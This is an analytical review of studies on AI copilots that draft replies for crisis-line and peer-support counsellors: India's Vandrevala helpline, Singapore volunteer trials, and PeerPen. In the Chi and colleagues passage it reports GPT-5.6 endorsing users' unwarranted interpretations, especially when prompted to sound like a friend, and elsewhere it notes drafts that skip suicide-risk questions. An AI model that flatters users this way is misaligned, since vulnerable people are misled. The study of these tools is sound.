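Counsellors at the Vandrevala Foundation can ask an AI to draft their next message during a live chat with a person in crisis. The foundation has run a free mental health helpline in India since 2009, and on 8 March 2025 it added the copilot to its WhatsApp service. More than 200 counsellors have had access, and the copilot has supported over a million of their messages in more than 200,000 conversations, according to *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*. By comparison, Koko's GPT-3 drafts went to about 4,000 people.

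For that study, researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, watched eight at work, surveyed 56 and analysed 27,778 messages that counsellors had edited. They learned a good deal about what counsellors think of the copilot and how they change its drafts, but did not measure whether it helps the people who write in.

### From request to reply

A counsellor can request a draft at any point in a chat. The draft appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor can send it unchanged, edit it or discard it. Some counsellors edit in the panel, while others copy the draft and edit it elsewhere. The copilot can also produce English replies when the support seeker writes in Hindi.

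The drafts follow the foundation's training guidelines by design. Most of those the researchers quote acknowledge the person's situation, offer some reassurance and end with a question. One draft, for someone who had moved and was single, mentioned their uncertainty and loneliness, continued "I can only imagine how this must weigh on your mind" and then asked what else had been difficult.

Counsellors seem to have some control over what the program writes. Asked in the survey which feature was most helpful, 31 of the 56 chose "basic prompt", 14 chose "advance prompt" and 11 chose "additional instructions". The "additional instructions" feature presumably lets a counsellor tell the program what the message should do. Without such an instruction, the counsellor leaves the subject of the reply to the program. The researchers do not name the language model behind the copilot or describe the safeguards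 they mention against harmful drafts.

The copilot has had a part in a million messages across 200,000 conversations, or about five per conversation. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,777 earlier chats at the same helpline, which were held without AI assistance and averaged 29 messages, counting both sides. If chats are still about that long and counsellors write half the messages, the copilot has been involved in roughly a third of what counsellors send.

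Counsellors varied widely around that average. Of the 28 whom the researchers interviewed or watched, 17 had requested no more than 500 drafts by March 2026, about a year after the launch. Two had requested more than 10,000, and one of them was a volunteer with less than six months' experience.

### Volunteers with master's degrees

Many of the helpline's counsellors are volunteers, including 19 of the 28 in the interviews and shadowing sessions. But 82% of the survey respondents had a postgraduate degree in psychology, and another 9% had an undergraduate one. The Vandrevala Foundation requires every counsellor to complete extensive online training, which takes at least a month according to *Vandrevala foundation*, a directory entry by the Indian news organisation IndiaSpend. Eligible counsellors can also run group sessions, offer paid consultations or join the staff when there is a vacancy,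 according to the foundation's *Skill Academy* page.

These volunteers have more in common with trainee professionals than with 7 Cups listeners, who may have had only an hour of training. They are better able to notice when a draft asks the wrong question, and they have a career reason to care about their own skills. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a service gave full drafts to untrained listeners, who would probably need the copilot more and correct it less.

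### Less stress, by their own account

Fifty-five of the 56 survey respondents (98.2%) rated the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, and the other chose the middle option, "somewhat helpful". The wording of the scale made a high figure likely, because three options were favourable and only two were unfavourable.

In most of the other questions, counsellors rated how far they agreed with a statement in the copilot's favour. People tend to agree with such statements, so the differences between the answers are more informative than their general level. Agreement was highest, at 83.9%, for the statement that the copilot helps counsellors structure and frame sentences. It was 80.4% for greater efficiency and 78.6% for less stress. Only 53.6% agreed that the move to the copilot fitted their own approach to counselling.

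The survey went out in April and May 2025, within three months of the launch, and only to the 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month. It therefore excluded those who had refused to try it or had given up within weeks. The response rate of 81% was good, but the foundation's leaders helped recruit participants for all three parts of the research, which may have made some counsellors reluctant to complain.

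The interviews suggest why the copilot might reduce stress. One counsellor, who called the work extremely exhausting and had to pause while talking about it, said the copilot allows a moment to think and "shifts the emotional load from a counselor to AI". Of the 20 interviewees, 18 talked about using it when they felt stuck, and 17 when they had too much to keep in mind. 7 Cups volunteers also told Yao and colleagues about getting stuck.

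Some counsellors also used the drafts as a second reading of the chat, which can help even if they send none of the program's words. One hadn't noticed that a support seeker's husband was absent until a draft mentioned it, and then saw the whole case differently. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees said the copilot had caught something they had missed.

The researchers did not report response times or the number of chats per shift, so the evidence for greater efficiency is again counsellors' opinion. If counsellors do work faster, the helpline could give each of them a lighter load or answer more people. Answering more people would shorten the queue, but might also reduce the relief that counsellors reported.

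### Repetition, missing context and quick solutions

Complaints look rare in the survey and common in the interviews. The table gives the number of people who made each one.

| Complaint about the copilot | Survey (of 56) | Interviews (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds robotic or like AI | 12 | 15 |
| Repeats itself | 13 | 11 |
| Rushes to solutions | 6 | 9 |
| Misses context | 10 | 8 |
| Has technical faults | 5 | 4 |

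The survey's complaint figures come from open questions, where counsellors had to think of a complaint and type it, while the praise came mostly from tick boxes. Comparing the 98.2% who found the copilot helpful with the 23.2% who found it repetitive may therefore make it look more popular than it is. Interviews give people time to remember what annoys them, but an interviewer's questions can also draw out complaints that matter little in practice. Seventeen survey respondents answered "none" when asked about barriers.

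Repetitive replies tire both the counsellor and the person seeking help. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, an interview study of young adults with suicidal thoughts, found that they disliked replies that felt robotic or not tailored enough to them. The services in that study may not have used AI, since overworked people also fall back on stock phrases. A copilot that repeats itself could worsen a problem that text lines already had.

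The complaint that the copilot offers solutions too early concerns the counselling itself. One interviewee had seen it jump to coping mechanisms "way too soon", and a survey respondent wrote that it left the support seeker too little room to open up. Inexperienced volunteers make the same mistake, and HAILEY sometimes did too. A draft that gives advice does not correct a counsellor who is already inclined to do so.

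The technical faults included blank drafts and slow loading. Some counsellors also found the drafts less accurate when they were handling several chats, which is when they have the least time to check a draft and are most tempted to rely on it.

### What counsellors changed

The researchers compared each draft with the message the counsellor sent, then used GPT-4.1 to sort the changes into types. A message could have more than one type of change, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

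| Change to the draft | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an empathy statement | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added an empathy statement | 7.5% |
| Other | 3.6% |
| Made the message less specific | 0.06% |

(The counts behind these percentages fit a total of about 27,021 messages, so some 750 of the 27,778 seem to have dropped out. Including them would lower the largest figure by 1.5 percentage points.)

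Counsellors cut questions mainly because the drafts contained so many. In the shadowing sessions, some removed or softened questions early in a chat to build rapport and let the support seeker lead. In a typical edit, a counsellor kept "I am here to support you" and deleted the request to choose what to talk about next. A question at the end of every message can make a conversation feel like an interview. Other counsellors valued the questions.

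More surprisingly, counsellors removed empathy statements over four times as often as they added them, though many had praised the copilot's empathic phrasing. A counsellor who is stuck may welcome "I can only imagine how painful this is" the first time but delete it when the copilot suggests it again. Some may also have shortened long drafts to save time.

These edits would lower a reply's score on some of the measures researchers have used for other tools. On EPITOME, the scale behind HAILEY, deleting a stock phrase and a needless question lowers the score even if the reply improves. A service that judged its counsellors by such a score would encourage them to leave the drafts unedited.

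The clearest improvement from counsellors' edits is greater specificity. They made 4,464 messages more specific and only 15 less so, which fits their complaint that the copilot missed context. One counsellor added "I read your earlier msgs too" to a draft about gender identity. The abbreviation by itself makes the message sound less like the copilot's writing.

None of the edit categories covers removing advice, correcting a fact or changing a question about safety. The researchers therefore can't show how often counsellors undid the copilot's premature solutions, although some of those edits were probably counted as removed questions. For example, one quoted draft asked for the person's "thoughts on trying small ways to practice self-compassion each day". This is advice phrased as a question, so cutting it would count as removing a question. The researchers checked a random sample of GPT-4.1's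 labels by hand but did not report how many were right.

### The other 70% of messages

The researchers started with 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors had sent while using the copilot between 8 March and 8 October 2025. They excluded the 66,431 messages (70.5%) for which the counsellor had rejected the draft or barely changed it, leaving 27,778 edited messages.

The researchers do not split that figure between the two groups, so the share of drafts that counsellors sent almost word for word is unknown. If counsellors rejected very few drafts, they sent about 70% of all messages nearly verbatim. If half of the omitted messages were rejections, the share would be about 35% of all messages, or 54% of the drafts that counsellors accepted. In Hsu and colleagues' much smaller study of CARE, volunteers sent 60% of the suggestions they clicked on without changing them.

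The researchers counted a message as barely changed if it scored above 0.9 against the AI draft on BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation that compares the runs of words two texts share. BLEU usually compares runs of one to four words, and identical texts score 1. Replacing one word in the middle of a 40-word draft gives a score of about 0.93. A counsellor who changed "husband" to "father" would have corrected a serious mistake, but the message would count as barely changed. The messages that the researchers left out may therefore include some of the most valuable checking.

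The interviews suggest more editing than the records do. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees said they always or usually edited the drafts, and the researchers describe "consistent, active mediation of AI outputs by counselors". In the records, however, counsellors substantially rewrote under a third of the messages. Interviewees may overstate how carefully they edit, or most counsellors may edit a lot while a few heavy users, who request thousands of drafts, do not. The researchers could settle this by reporting the edits for each counsellor.

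A high rate of unedited messages would not prove carelessness, since a good draft needs no changes. But the arrangement's safety depends on the counsellor reading each draft critically, and the message records can't show whether that happened. Researchers could test this by planting obvious errors in drafts during simulated chats and counting how many the counsellors send uncorrected.

### High-risk chats

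Counsellors disagreed most about how much the copilot helped in suicidal and self-harm cases. In answers to open survey questions, 11 respondents said it helped most in these cases, and eight said it helped least in them. Opinions also varied with experience. The table shows this variation and two other survey answers.

| Experience | Respondents | Helps ensure physical safety | Has reduced stress | Has enhanced skills |
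|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20 | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| 6 to 12 months | 13 | 85% | 69% | 77% |
| 1 to 3 years | 16 | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Over 3 years | 7 | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| All | 56 | 67.9% | 78.6% | 69.6% |

The newest counsellors were the least convinced that the copilot made anyone safer, although designers usually expect beginners to gain most from help with hard conversations. Most of the unconvinced were neutral, and only four people in the whole survey disagreed with the statement. The newest counsellors may have handled too few dangerous cases to judge. Nine of the 20 newest counsellors agreed, compared with 29 of the other 36 (p = 0.015 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). That would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had predicted the difference, but with so many survey items to compare, one gap of this size could be chance.

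Workload is another possible explanation. A counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often handles up to three chats at once, liked the copilot because it suggested extra safety checks. Another, with less than six months' experience, handles one chat at a time and said that in high-risk cases "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot". A reminder to ask about safety is useful to a counsellor handling three chats, but the draft mostly delays a counsellor who has only one.

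In survey comments, some counsellors said the copilot was of limited use in detecting suicidal thoughts and less accurate with "ladder-up" questions in severe cases. On crisis lines, these questions usually move step by step from thoughts of suicide to a plan, the means and the timing. A draft that skips a step could lead the counsellor to misjudge the danger.

The researchers did not report how many of the 14,856 questions that counsellors removed were about suicide or safety. Removing "Do you have the pills with you?" may do harm, unlike removing "What would you like to focus on?" They also did not report how many drafts were harmful. Counsellors' belief that the copilot improves safety is no substitute for that number, because they would not know about the dangers they had missed. If one in ten thousand supported messages were dangerous, a million would include a hundred dangerous ones.

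### More skilled, or only more fluent?

In the survey, 69.6% of counsellors agreed that the copilot had enhanced their skills, and 7.1% disagreed. In the interviews, 11 of 20 counsellors worried about losing skill and 17 talked about gains, so at least eight expressed both views.

The methods account for some of the remaining difference. The survey covered people who had kept using the copilot, and reached them soon after the launch, when there had been little time for any skill to fade. The interviews included people who had stopped or never started. One volunteer avoided the copilot because she wanted to learn crisis counselling herself, and believed that using AI would prevent it. (The study does not give her reasons in more detail.)

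Another new volunteer worried about what would happen "when I need to shift to calls". The helpline also takes phone calls, in which counsellors have to respond at once and without a draft. With permission, the foundation could test for deskilling by comparing recorded calls by counsellors who had trained with and without the copilot. A difference would be hard to interpret unless the foundation had randomly chosen who got the copilot first, which it could have done during a gradual launch.

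Counsellors' belief that their skills had improved declined with experience, from an average of 3.90 out of 5 among the newest to 3.57 among the most senior. The senior group has only seven people, so if one of them changed an answer by two points, the group's average would move by almost 0.3. The trend is plausible, since beginners have more to learn, but these averages are weak evidence for it.

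These answers also don't show that anyone's skill changed. Louie and colleagues found that confidence can rise while empathy scores fall. The copilot's researchers acknowledge the problem and cite the Polish colonoscopy study as a reason to take the interviewees' worries seriously. They did not test how counsellors write without the copilot, so it is still unclear whether using it improves or weakens their skills.

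### Twenty-three measures without a source

In their discussion, the researchers mention earlier work at this helpline in which a counsellor with the copilot "improved counseling quality across 23 distinct metrics". If true, this would be the most important finding about the copilot, because all the other evidence comes from counsellors' opinions or their edits. But the researchers cite no source for it, and no matching study turns up in PubMed, preprint archives or a general web search.

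The claim should not count as evidence for now, because without the study nobody outside the project can know what the 23 measures were, who or what scored them, or how large the gains were. If a language model graded the text, the result would share the weakness of HAILEY's automatic score, and 23 measures of the same messages would be much weaker evidence than 23 separate confirmations. The study might also have compared counsellors who chose to use the copilot with those who did not, as Koko's test did.

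The researchers acknowledge having no data on symptoms, engagement or satisfaction, and suggest collecting anonymous feedback or short surveys after each chat. They also propose adapting a standard questionnaire about the bond between counsellor and client. The foundation may already have some of the data they need, since its page for volunteers describes software that monitors counselling quality, with emphasis on "the voice of the customer". Switching the copilot on for randomly chosen shifts and comparing all the chats from shifts with and without it would give much better evidence than another survey of counsellors.

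Several researchers have declared interests in health technology. Akshay Swaminathan, one of three joint first authors, works for Benchmark Health and owns shares in Benchmark, Daybreak Health and Cerebral. Another author works for Coherence Health and a third for Microsoft, and both own shares in their employers. Nigam Shah, a senior author, co-founded two health data companies and advises others, including drug companies. Divyanjali Verma, who belongs to the foundation, helped plan the study, gather the data and write the paper.

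None of this makes the findings wrong, and the researchers criticise the copilot's design, which one would not expect in an advertisement. But they do not say who built the copilot, so readers can't tell whether any of the researchers were evaluating their own work.

### Were support seekers told?

There is no public evidence that the helpline told support seekers about the copilot. The researchers do not mention disclosure in their account of how it works. An undated version of the Vandrevala Foundation's *Privacy Policy*, online shortly after the launch, covers the WhatsApp service but does not mention AI or drafted replies. It lists "consent-based research", software that detects signs of self-harm, and outside companies that store and process data. Some of these headings might arguably cover a drafting tool, but a person in distress could not be expected to work that out.

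The policy is a poor basis for consent in other ways too. It requires users of the site to be at least 18, but in Shah and colleagues' data from the WhatsApp line, 12% of the support seekers whose age was known were under 18. It also states that the services are not intended for crises or emergencies, which is hard to reconcile with running a crisis helpline.

Public descriptions of the helpline emphasise its people. Its entry in the international directory Find Helpline, *Vandrevala Foundation crisis intervention helpline*, reads "you will talk to one of our trained counselors or volunteers". This promise still holds with the copilot, but readers could easily assume, as with Koko's similar promise, that the counsellor also writes the messages.

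Some support seekers may have received a notice about the copilot that has not been made public. Many chats begin with messages, clearly marked as automated, that explain the helpline's policies and ask what the person needs. One of these could mention the copilot, but neither study gives their wording. Shah and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, treat how far to disclose AI assistance as an open question. It has practical consequences for counsellors, because support seekers do ask whether they are talking to an AI, and 14 of the 20 counsellors interviewed had used the copilot less after being asked.

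Unlike Koko's, this research went to a review board, which decided that it did not qualify as human subjects research. That decision concerned the study, and the researchers do not mention any independent review of the choice to put AI drafts into crisis chats.

### The case against complete drafts

The researchers end by criticising the design that counsellors had rated highly. They argue that people who ask for a human counsellor are owed one who is engaged, competent and present. When the counsellor's job is to approve or edit finished messages, the tool may save effort but make the counsellor less engaged. If the counsellor only presses "send", there is less reason to have one.

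This is an argument from what counsellors told them, without a comparison between full drafts and anything else. It is still persuasive, because the benefits counsellors described do not all require a full draft. Several of the researchers' alternatives would keep some of them:

| Alternative | What it might preserve | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Short hints in place of drafts | The counsellor's own wording | May save less time |
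| Separate parts, such as a safety flag or an empathy statement | Reminders about what the counsellor has missed | Counsellors often delete empathy statements |
| A limit on drafts per conversation | Regular unaided writing | The limit could run out before the person mentions a suicide plan |
| Drafts only in certain phases of a chat | A first contact in the counsellor's own words | A crisis does not keep to phases |

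(The difficulties are not the researchers' own, except the first.)

Safety flags and reminders of missed details look the most promising, since they match what counsellors valued and let them write the reply themselves. Half of the interviewees also asked for summaries, which Salmi and colleagues thought their Dutch counsellors needed too. Suggested empathy statements look less promising because counsellors removed so many of them.

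Earlier experiments suggest that lighter tools may have limited benefits. HAILEY's suggested edits produced a small gain, and counsellors at the Dutch helpline seldom opened their old chats at a useful moment. A tool designed to protect counsellors' skills can't help if they don't open it during a crisis. Full drafts may be popular because they require so little effort when counsellors have little to spare.

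The researchers also suggest a fully automated service for people who are willing to talk to an AI, with a human available if needed. Counsellors would have fewer chats, and their tools would not need to be built around speed. The plan depends on people knowing at the start what kind of help they need. Someone could choose the AI because it seems less embarrassing, and disclose a suicide attempt twenty minutes later. The researchers describe the plan's feasibility as an open question.

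They also propose moving the AI from live chats to training, which has already been tested on a small scale at the same helpline. In *Synthetic LLM Patients for the Training of Crisis Counselors*, Wang, Supekar and Yang built simulated support seekers from 1.7 million of the helpline's past messages. GPT-4o replaced names, dates and places, and the program then used details such as age, writing style and main problem to create each character. Twenty-four counsellors tried the characters in 54 practice chats and gave them a median score of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness in training new colleagues.

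Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone counselled better afterwards. Counsellors also found some of the simulated people too easy to help. One character became optimistic "quite soon", whereas real people often return to the same problem after finding a way to cope. Another volunteered information even when the counsellor deliberately asked nothing. A beginner who practised with them could conclude that quick solutions work.

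## The Singapore studies: where volunteers and professionals disagree

Most AI writing assistants for peer counsellors, including HAILEY, Koko's drafting tool and the Vandrevala copilot, let the counsellor decide what to send. This protects the support seeker only if the counsellor can recognise a bad suggestion. Research in Singapore partly tests whether counsellors can. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, trained volunteers chatted with a simulated support seeker while a program suggested replies, and mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings. The professionals often found fault with what the volunteers had sent.

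### Twelve volunteers and a simulated student

The twelve volunteers had between one and more than ten years of experience as peer supporters. Each came to the lab and chatted by text with GPT-4o, which played a pre-university student who was anxious about grades and drifting away from friends. The chats averaged half an hour and 34 messages, counting both sides.

After each message from the student, another GPT-4o program offered three replies. One followed motivational interviewing, one expressed empathy, and one gave reassurance or information. The volunteer could insert, change or ignore a suggestion. A display above the chat showed the student's emotion as an emoji and as graphs of valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how intense it was). GPT-4o supplied these values along with the student's messages, so the display showed the emotion the program was meant to act out,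 whereas software would have to estimate a real person's emotion.

The volunteers then watched their own recordings and explained their choices. Later, four counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker each reviewed two of the chats, commenting as they watched. Each chat had only one reviewer, so the study can't show how much professionals would agree with each other. It also had no comparison group without suggestions.

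By the message counts, the volunteers sent about 200 replies and used suggestions in 36 of them. They altered or combined the suggestions in 30 replies and sent the other six largely unchanged. This looks like careful review, but use was uneven. Two volunteers accounted for half of the 36 replies and used suggestions in two thirds of their own, while three volunteers used none.

Volunteers valued the suggestions mainly as a starting point when they were unsure what to say. Seven thought the suggestions matched their training, and one found some of them better than what they would have typed. Four complained that the suggestions did not fit the conversation well, three said they sounded like a textbook, and three said they came too late. The emotion display was less popular, and six volunteers barely looked at it.

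### Kind words at the wrong moment

The professionals saw good work too, especially when volunteers paraphrased the student's words or explained that a feeling was normal. They often complained that volunteers gave advice before understanding the problem. Volunteers also assumed feelings that the student had not expressed, asked two questions at once and repeated stock phrases such as "Thanks for sharing".

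In one chat, the student wrote about drifting apart from friends and feeling "quite isolated". The volunteer was a retired man with more than six years of face-to-face experience. The program suggested three replies to him. The first was an open question about the student's feelings, the second was a sentence of sympathy, and the third welcomed the student and asked whether they wanted advice or "a resource I could point you to". He sent the third almost word for word, adding only that the student didn't have to go through this alone.

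The medical social worker who reviewed the chat called his reply appropriate but "not natural as a first move". She would have preferred an open question inviting the student to say more. The program had offered one, but he didn't choose it. Neither his reply nor any of the three suggestions mentioned the friends. His addition made the message warmer, but the message still led towards advice.

Another volunteer received the same message from the student. One suggestion described such feelings as normal and recommended a school counsellor or therapist. The volunteer kept the reassurance but replaced the referral with a question about whether the friends had been meeting less often. The professionals generally saw this kind of rewriting as good judgement.

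The retired volunteer's chat also contained a possible warning sign, when the student spoke of wanting to "escape from all these". This could mean wanting a break from exams or wanting to die, and the volunteer could find out only by asking. The professionals regarded moving quickly to solutions at such moments as a critical weakness. The simulated student's script contains a similar line, so other volunteers may have seen it too, but the researchers do not report how many asked about it. The published instructions for generating the suggestions don't appear to call for any check on safety.

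The suggestions did not cause all of these problems. Professionals also found early advice in chats where volunteers had used no suggestions. In one of these chats, the volunteer sounded so scripted that the reviewer wondered whether a real peer supporter was writing. The reviewer preferred the suggestions that the volunteer had ignored. But the professionals criticised some suggestions for offering solutions too soon.

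The volunteers also got little sign of their mistakes during the chat. The simulated student thanked them often and cheered up implausibly fast, in one case within 11 minutes. One reviewer noticed that the emotion display showed the student's mood improving after replies that should have annoyed a real person. Louie and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated people who responded the same way to warm and cold replies.

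### Why fluent wording gets through

A reviewer can quickly see whether a draft is polite, warm and grammatical. Judging whether it suits this person at this moment takes an independent idea of what the reply should do, which a beginner lacks. *First, Do No Harm* (2025) gives the example of a person who wonders whether others would be better off without them, and a novice who answers that their family surely loves them. The paper explains that this answer sounds caring but discourages the person from saying more and skips the question of suicide. The example is only an illustration, but a program could easily write the same reply.

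AI drafts are also likely to compare well with a volunteer's own. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that raters gave replies from three language models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for replies by people with a psychology background. Less experienced users may even use AI to check their own work. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), novice therapists used AI summaries to double-check their interpretations, the reverse of the usual arrangement in which people review the AI's output.

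The most direct evidence on supportive messages comes from Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*. They studied replies that endorse the writer's view of events or of another person. Suppose someone writes, "My flatmate went out without me again. She obviously can't stand me." The reply "You deserve friends who actually like you" is comforting, but it treats a guess about the flatmate as fact. (This example is invented.)

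Ninety-four American adults without clinical training looked for such endorsement in replies by GPT-5.6. About three people rated each reply, and by majority vote they caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked (60%, with a plausible range of 42% to 75%). They were better at spotting soothing language, catching 86% of it. The untrained raters had been told what to look for, which a volunteer in a live chat normally would not be.

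These raters were not volunteers, and even brief training might have helped them. The two trained raters also agreed only modestly with each other about endorsement (kappa 0.40), so the standard is uncertain. Endorsement can also be right, when someone has been treated unfairly. The result is still worrying for peer support, because Chi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 endorsed the writer's interpretation more often when told to write as a close friend than as a therapist, by 13 percentage points. Untrained raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. A service that asks its tool to sound like a peer could therefore get more unwarranted endorsement, which its volunteers find hard to see.

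*For the record*, a review of voice software that drafts medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. In peer counselling, a draft reply can look complete even when it lacks a question about safety.

Professional training reduces the risk of following a wrong AI suggestion but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test with supportive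 messages, and the Singapore researchers did not plant any bad suggestions.

### Peer support has its own standards

One objection is that the professionals were judging peer support as if it were therapy. A peer supporter is supposed to be an equal who has been through something similar, and may talk about personal experience or offer practical help where a therapist would hold back. The Singapore researchers describe the professionals' assessments as one perspective rather than a benchmark, and point out that many counselling models come from Western psychology. In Singapore, where people often express distress indirectly, a short practical reply may feel more considerate than a long exploration of feelings.

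Peer workers elsewhere have similar concerns. Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users at an organisation in New Jersey. The participants feared that AI output would bring clinical norms into peer work and push it towards problem-solving. They wanted peers to interpret any suggestion before using it. They were responding to comic strips about a tool that would recommend services and activities, so their views are more about the use of AI in peer work in principle than about the wording of replies.

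The objection is stronger against some of the professionals' criticisms than others:

| Criticism | Example from the chats | How well peer standards answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about oneself | "I am just like you too" | Fairly well, since shared experience is central to peer support |
| Mechanical validation | Repeated thanks for sharing | Poorly, since peers also want to sound genuine |
| Early advice | Offering resources before asking about the lost friends | Only partly |
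| Unexplored risk | The wish to "escape from all these" | Hardly at all |

Many volunteers themselves disapprove of giving advice early. The twelve in the lab said they avoided giving advice, and peer supporters whom Sim and Choo interviewed described holding back solutions until a person feels heard. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the volunteers were doing rather than what good support is. The professionals accepted informal reassurance and limited self-disclosure from peers. There was no real support seeker to ask which replies had helped.

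Volunteers may still be good at reviewing suggestions for tone, clarity and personal voice. They edited for these qualities and noticed phrases that sounded scripted, which are things a peer can judge well. The study gives much less reason to trust their review for timing and risk.

### Who answers for a bad chat

In their 2026 paper on emotional labour, Sim and Choo asked what responsibility volunteers already carry. Emotional labour is the work of managing one's own feelings to look after someone else's. One volunteer described weighing every word three or four times for fear of upsetting a fragile person, and feeling empty afterwards. The paper draws on the same twenty interviews as their 2025 report, so the two are not independent evidence.

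In practice, volunteers mostly held themselves accountable. They often relied on personal judgement to decide when to break confidentiality or call for help. When one volunteer was 17, a classmate sent her a suicide note and she did not know where he was. She called the police, but that did not help, so she repeatedly rang her group's chairperson until he took over. Some organisations shared the burden better than others. In one programme, volunteers met weekly, saw a therapist every other week and could have someone else take their shift by saying they were "feeling like a red today". At another, a volunteer found that staff could do little except remind her to look after herself.

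None of the volunteers quoted says who should be accountable for a harmful AI draft. Sim and Choo argue that volunteers would currently have to detect and correct the program's failures, while the program influenced the conversation without being accountable. Legal responsibility aside, this is a fair objection to human review as a safeguard. A service that adds drafts and tells volunteers they are in charge gives them another duty, and may leave them to take the blame when a draft causes harm.

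The volunteers would hand over only limited tasks to AI. Four of the twenty suggested editable templates or proposed replies, and one wanted summaries of conversations. Four thought AI could keep a support seeker company in low-risk situations until a person was free. One of them put the limit at about three on a crisis scale of one to ten, because above that people would "see the letters but won't be reading". Six warned against relying on AI in emotionally complex conversations. These numbers may understate support for each idea, since the published interview guide contains no question about AI and people may not have thought of it.

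### Flags, handovers and limits

Both studies point towards safeguards that do not depend on the volunteer noticing everything. Neither tested them.

Risk flags would address omissions most directly. Professionals in the Singapore study wanted risk indicators in the display, and the researchers propose flagging when a volunteer should escalate. The support seeker's message should trigger the flag before any draft appears, because a soothing draft could lead the volunteer to overlook the warning. The flag should not rely on an emotion graph, which can show improvement while the person is still in danger.

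False alarms would be a problem. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 chats involve serious risk, and that a flag catches 18 of them but also goes off in 5% of the other 980. Only about one in four of its 67 alarms would be real, and volunteers might start to ignore it. A false alarm would do less harm if the flag prompted volunteers to ask a direct question about safety than if it ended the chat or summoned staff every time.

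Changing the suggestions themselves could make volunteers review them more actively. The professionals recommended showing empathetic replies early and solutions only later. Sim and Choo propose giving volunteers only a partial explanation or making them revise a draft before sending it. This could prevent thoughtless approval, but having to edit a draft doesn't necessarily make people reconsider its purpose. The retired volunteer added a sentence of his own, and his reply still offered advice too soon.

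The volunteers' own reservations support withholding ordinary drafts in high-risk chats, although counsellors on the Vandrevala helpline were divided about the value of drafts in those chats. But withholding drafts would also remove help when an inexperienced volunteer most needs it. A service could instead show safety questions that professionals have written in advance, and a button that brings in a trained colleague and passes on a summary so that the support seeker does not have to start again. This would work only if a trained colleague were available. Five of the twenty interviewees relied on a member of staff who ran their programme, and it was unclear whether those staff needed any training in peer support.

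## Trust in who wrote the message: PeerPen and a study of client suspicion

Even a safe, well-timed reply can lose some of its value if the support seeker doubts that a volunteer wrote it. People who tried PeerPen expected this doubt to spread once AI writing tools became common. Support seekers on the Vandrevala helpline were asking counsellors whether they were bots even before the copilot arrived.

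### Writing with PeerPen

PeerPen, which Kim and colleagues presented in September 2026, imitates a Reddit comment page. Its Generate button drafts a complete reply to a post. Its Improve button works on whatever is in the comment box and suggests sentences to replace or insert, much as HAILEY does.

Both buttons run on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The researchers trained these versions on exchanges from r/SuicideWatch and steered them towards the kind of reply members had upvoted. In an earlier evaluation, raters preferred the improved replies to the originals in 82% of comparisons.

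Fifteen people living in the United States tried PeerPen in hour-long sessions, each answering four or five real posts. They had to use both buttons at first and could then work as they liked. Eight said they were mainly observers, who read mental health forums but seldom reply because they are uncomfortable writing supportive messages.

Several participants, including at least four of the observers, said PeerPen made them more willing to reply. One was afraid of saying the wrong thing to someone in distress and liked having a "launch pad". The researchers did not check whether anyone posted more afterwards. The tool created work for other participants. Two found it slow and its suggestions repetitive, and a third saved no effort because the drafts matched neither her voice nor what she would have said.

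Participants also rated the replies they had just submitted. Empathy averaged 4.59 out of 5 for 17 generated replies and 4.63 for 54 improved ones, and safety averaged above 4.7 for both. These scores are weak evidence of quality, because participants were judging messages they had chosen to send and wrote none without the tool for comparison. The largest gap was in practical guidance (3.82 for generated replies, 4.24 for improved ones), but with so few replies it could easily be due to chance.

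### Whose reply is it?

Participants felt more like authors when they had written something first. One preferred to write her own reply and then click Improve, and described the result as "about a 50-50 effort". Two others felt they were mostly cleaning up the program's text, and one of them suggested reversing the order so he could write first.

Kim and colleagues conclude that ownership depends more on who starts and directs the reply than on how much of the text comes from the AI. This is plausible, but the study can't separate the two factors. Replies that begin as AI drafts usually contain more AI text, and the researchers did not assign some people to write first and others to edit.

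Drafts also lacked the participants' own experiences, which two of them would normally have used to relate to the person posting. In one of Gueorguieva and colleagues' samples, 68.2% of top-rated Reddit replies mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, but none of the replies from the three language models in their first study did. A volunteer can add such an experience to a draft, but a program can only generate a made-up one, as HAILEY sometimes did in its suggestions.

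Five participants were uncomfortable using AI to answer emotionally heavy or suicidal posts, and several said they would not do it however good the output was. One said that generating text on such subjects "feels... fake". PeerPen's models were trained on data from a suicide forum, which contains the kind of posts these participants didn't want to use it for. But another participant thought the tool could help most in risky situations, when a responder panics and doesn't know what to say.

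The participant who had liked the "launch pad" also raised one of the more serious objections. She worried that an easy reply lets the writer skip imagining how the other person feels. If she is right, PeerPen saves volunteers some effort that they should be making. She would use PeerPen with an anonymous stranger, but not with someone she knew.

### Authorship spillover

Participants expected the harm to extend to people who never used the tool. If readers knew that PeerPen existed, they might wonder who wrote any comment, including those written without it. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover. One participant imagined a support seeker asking, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?"

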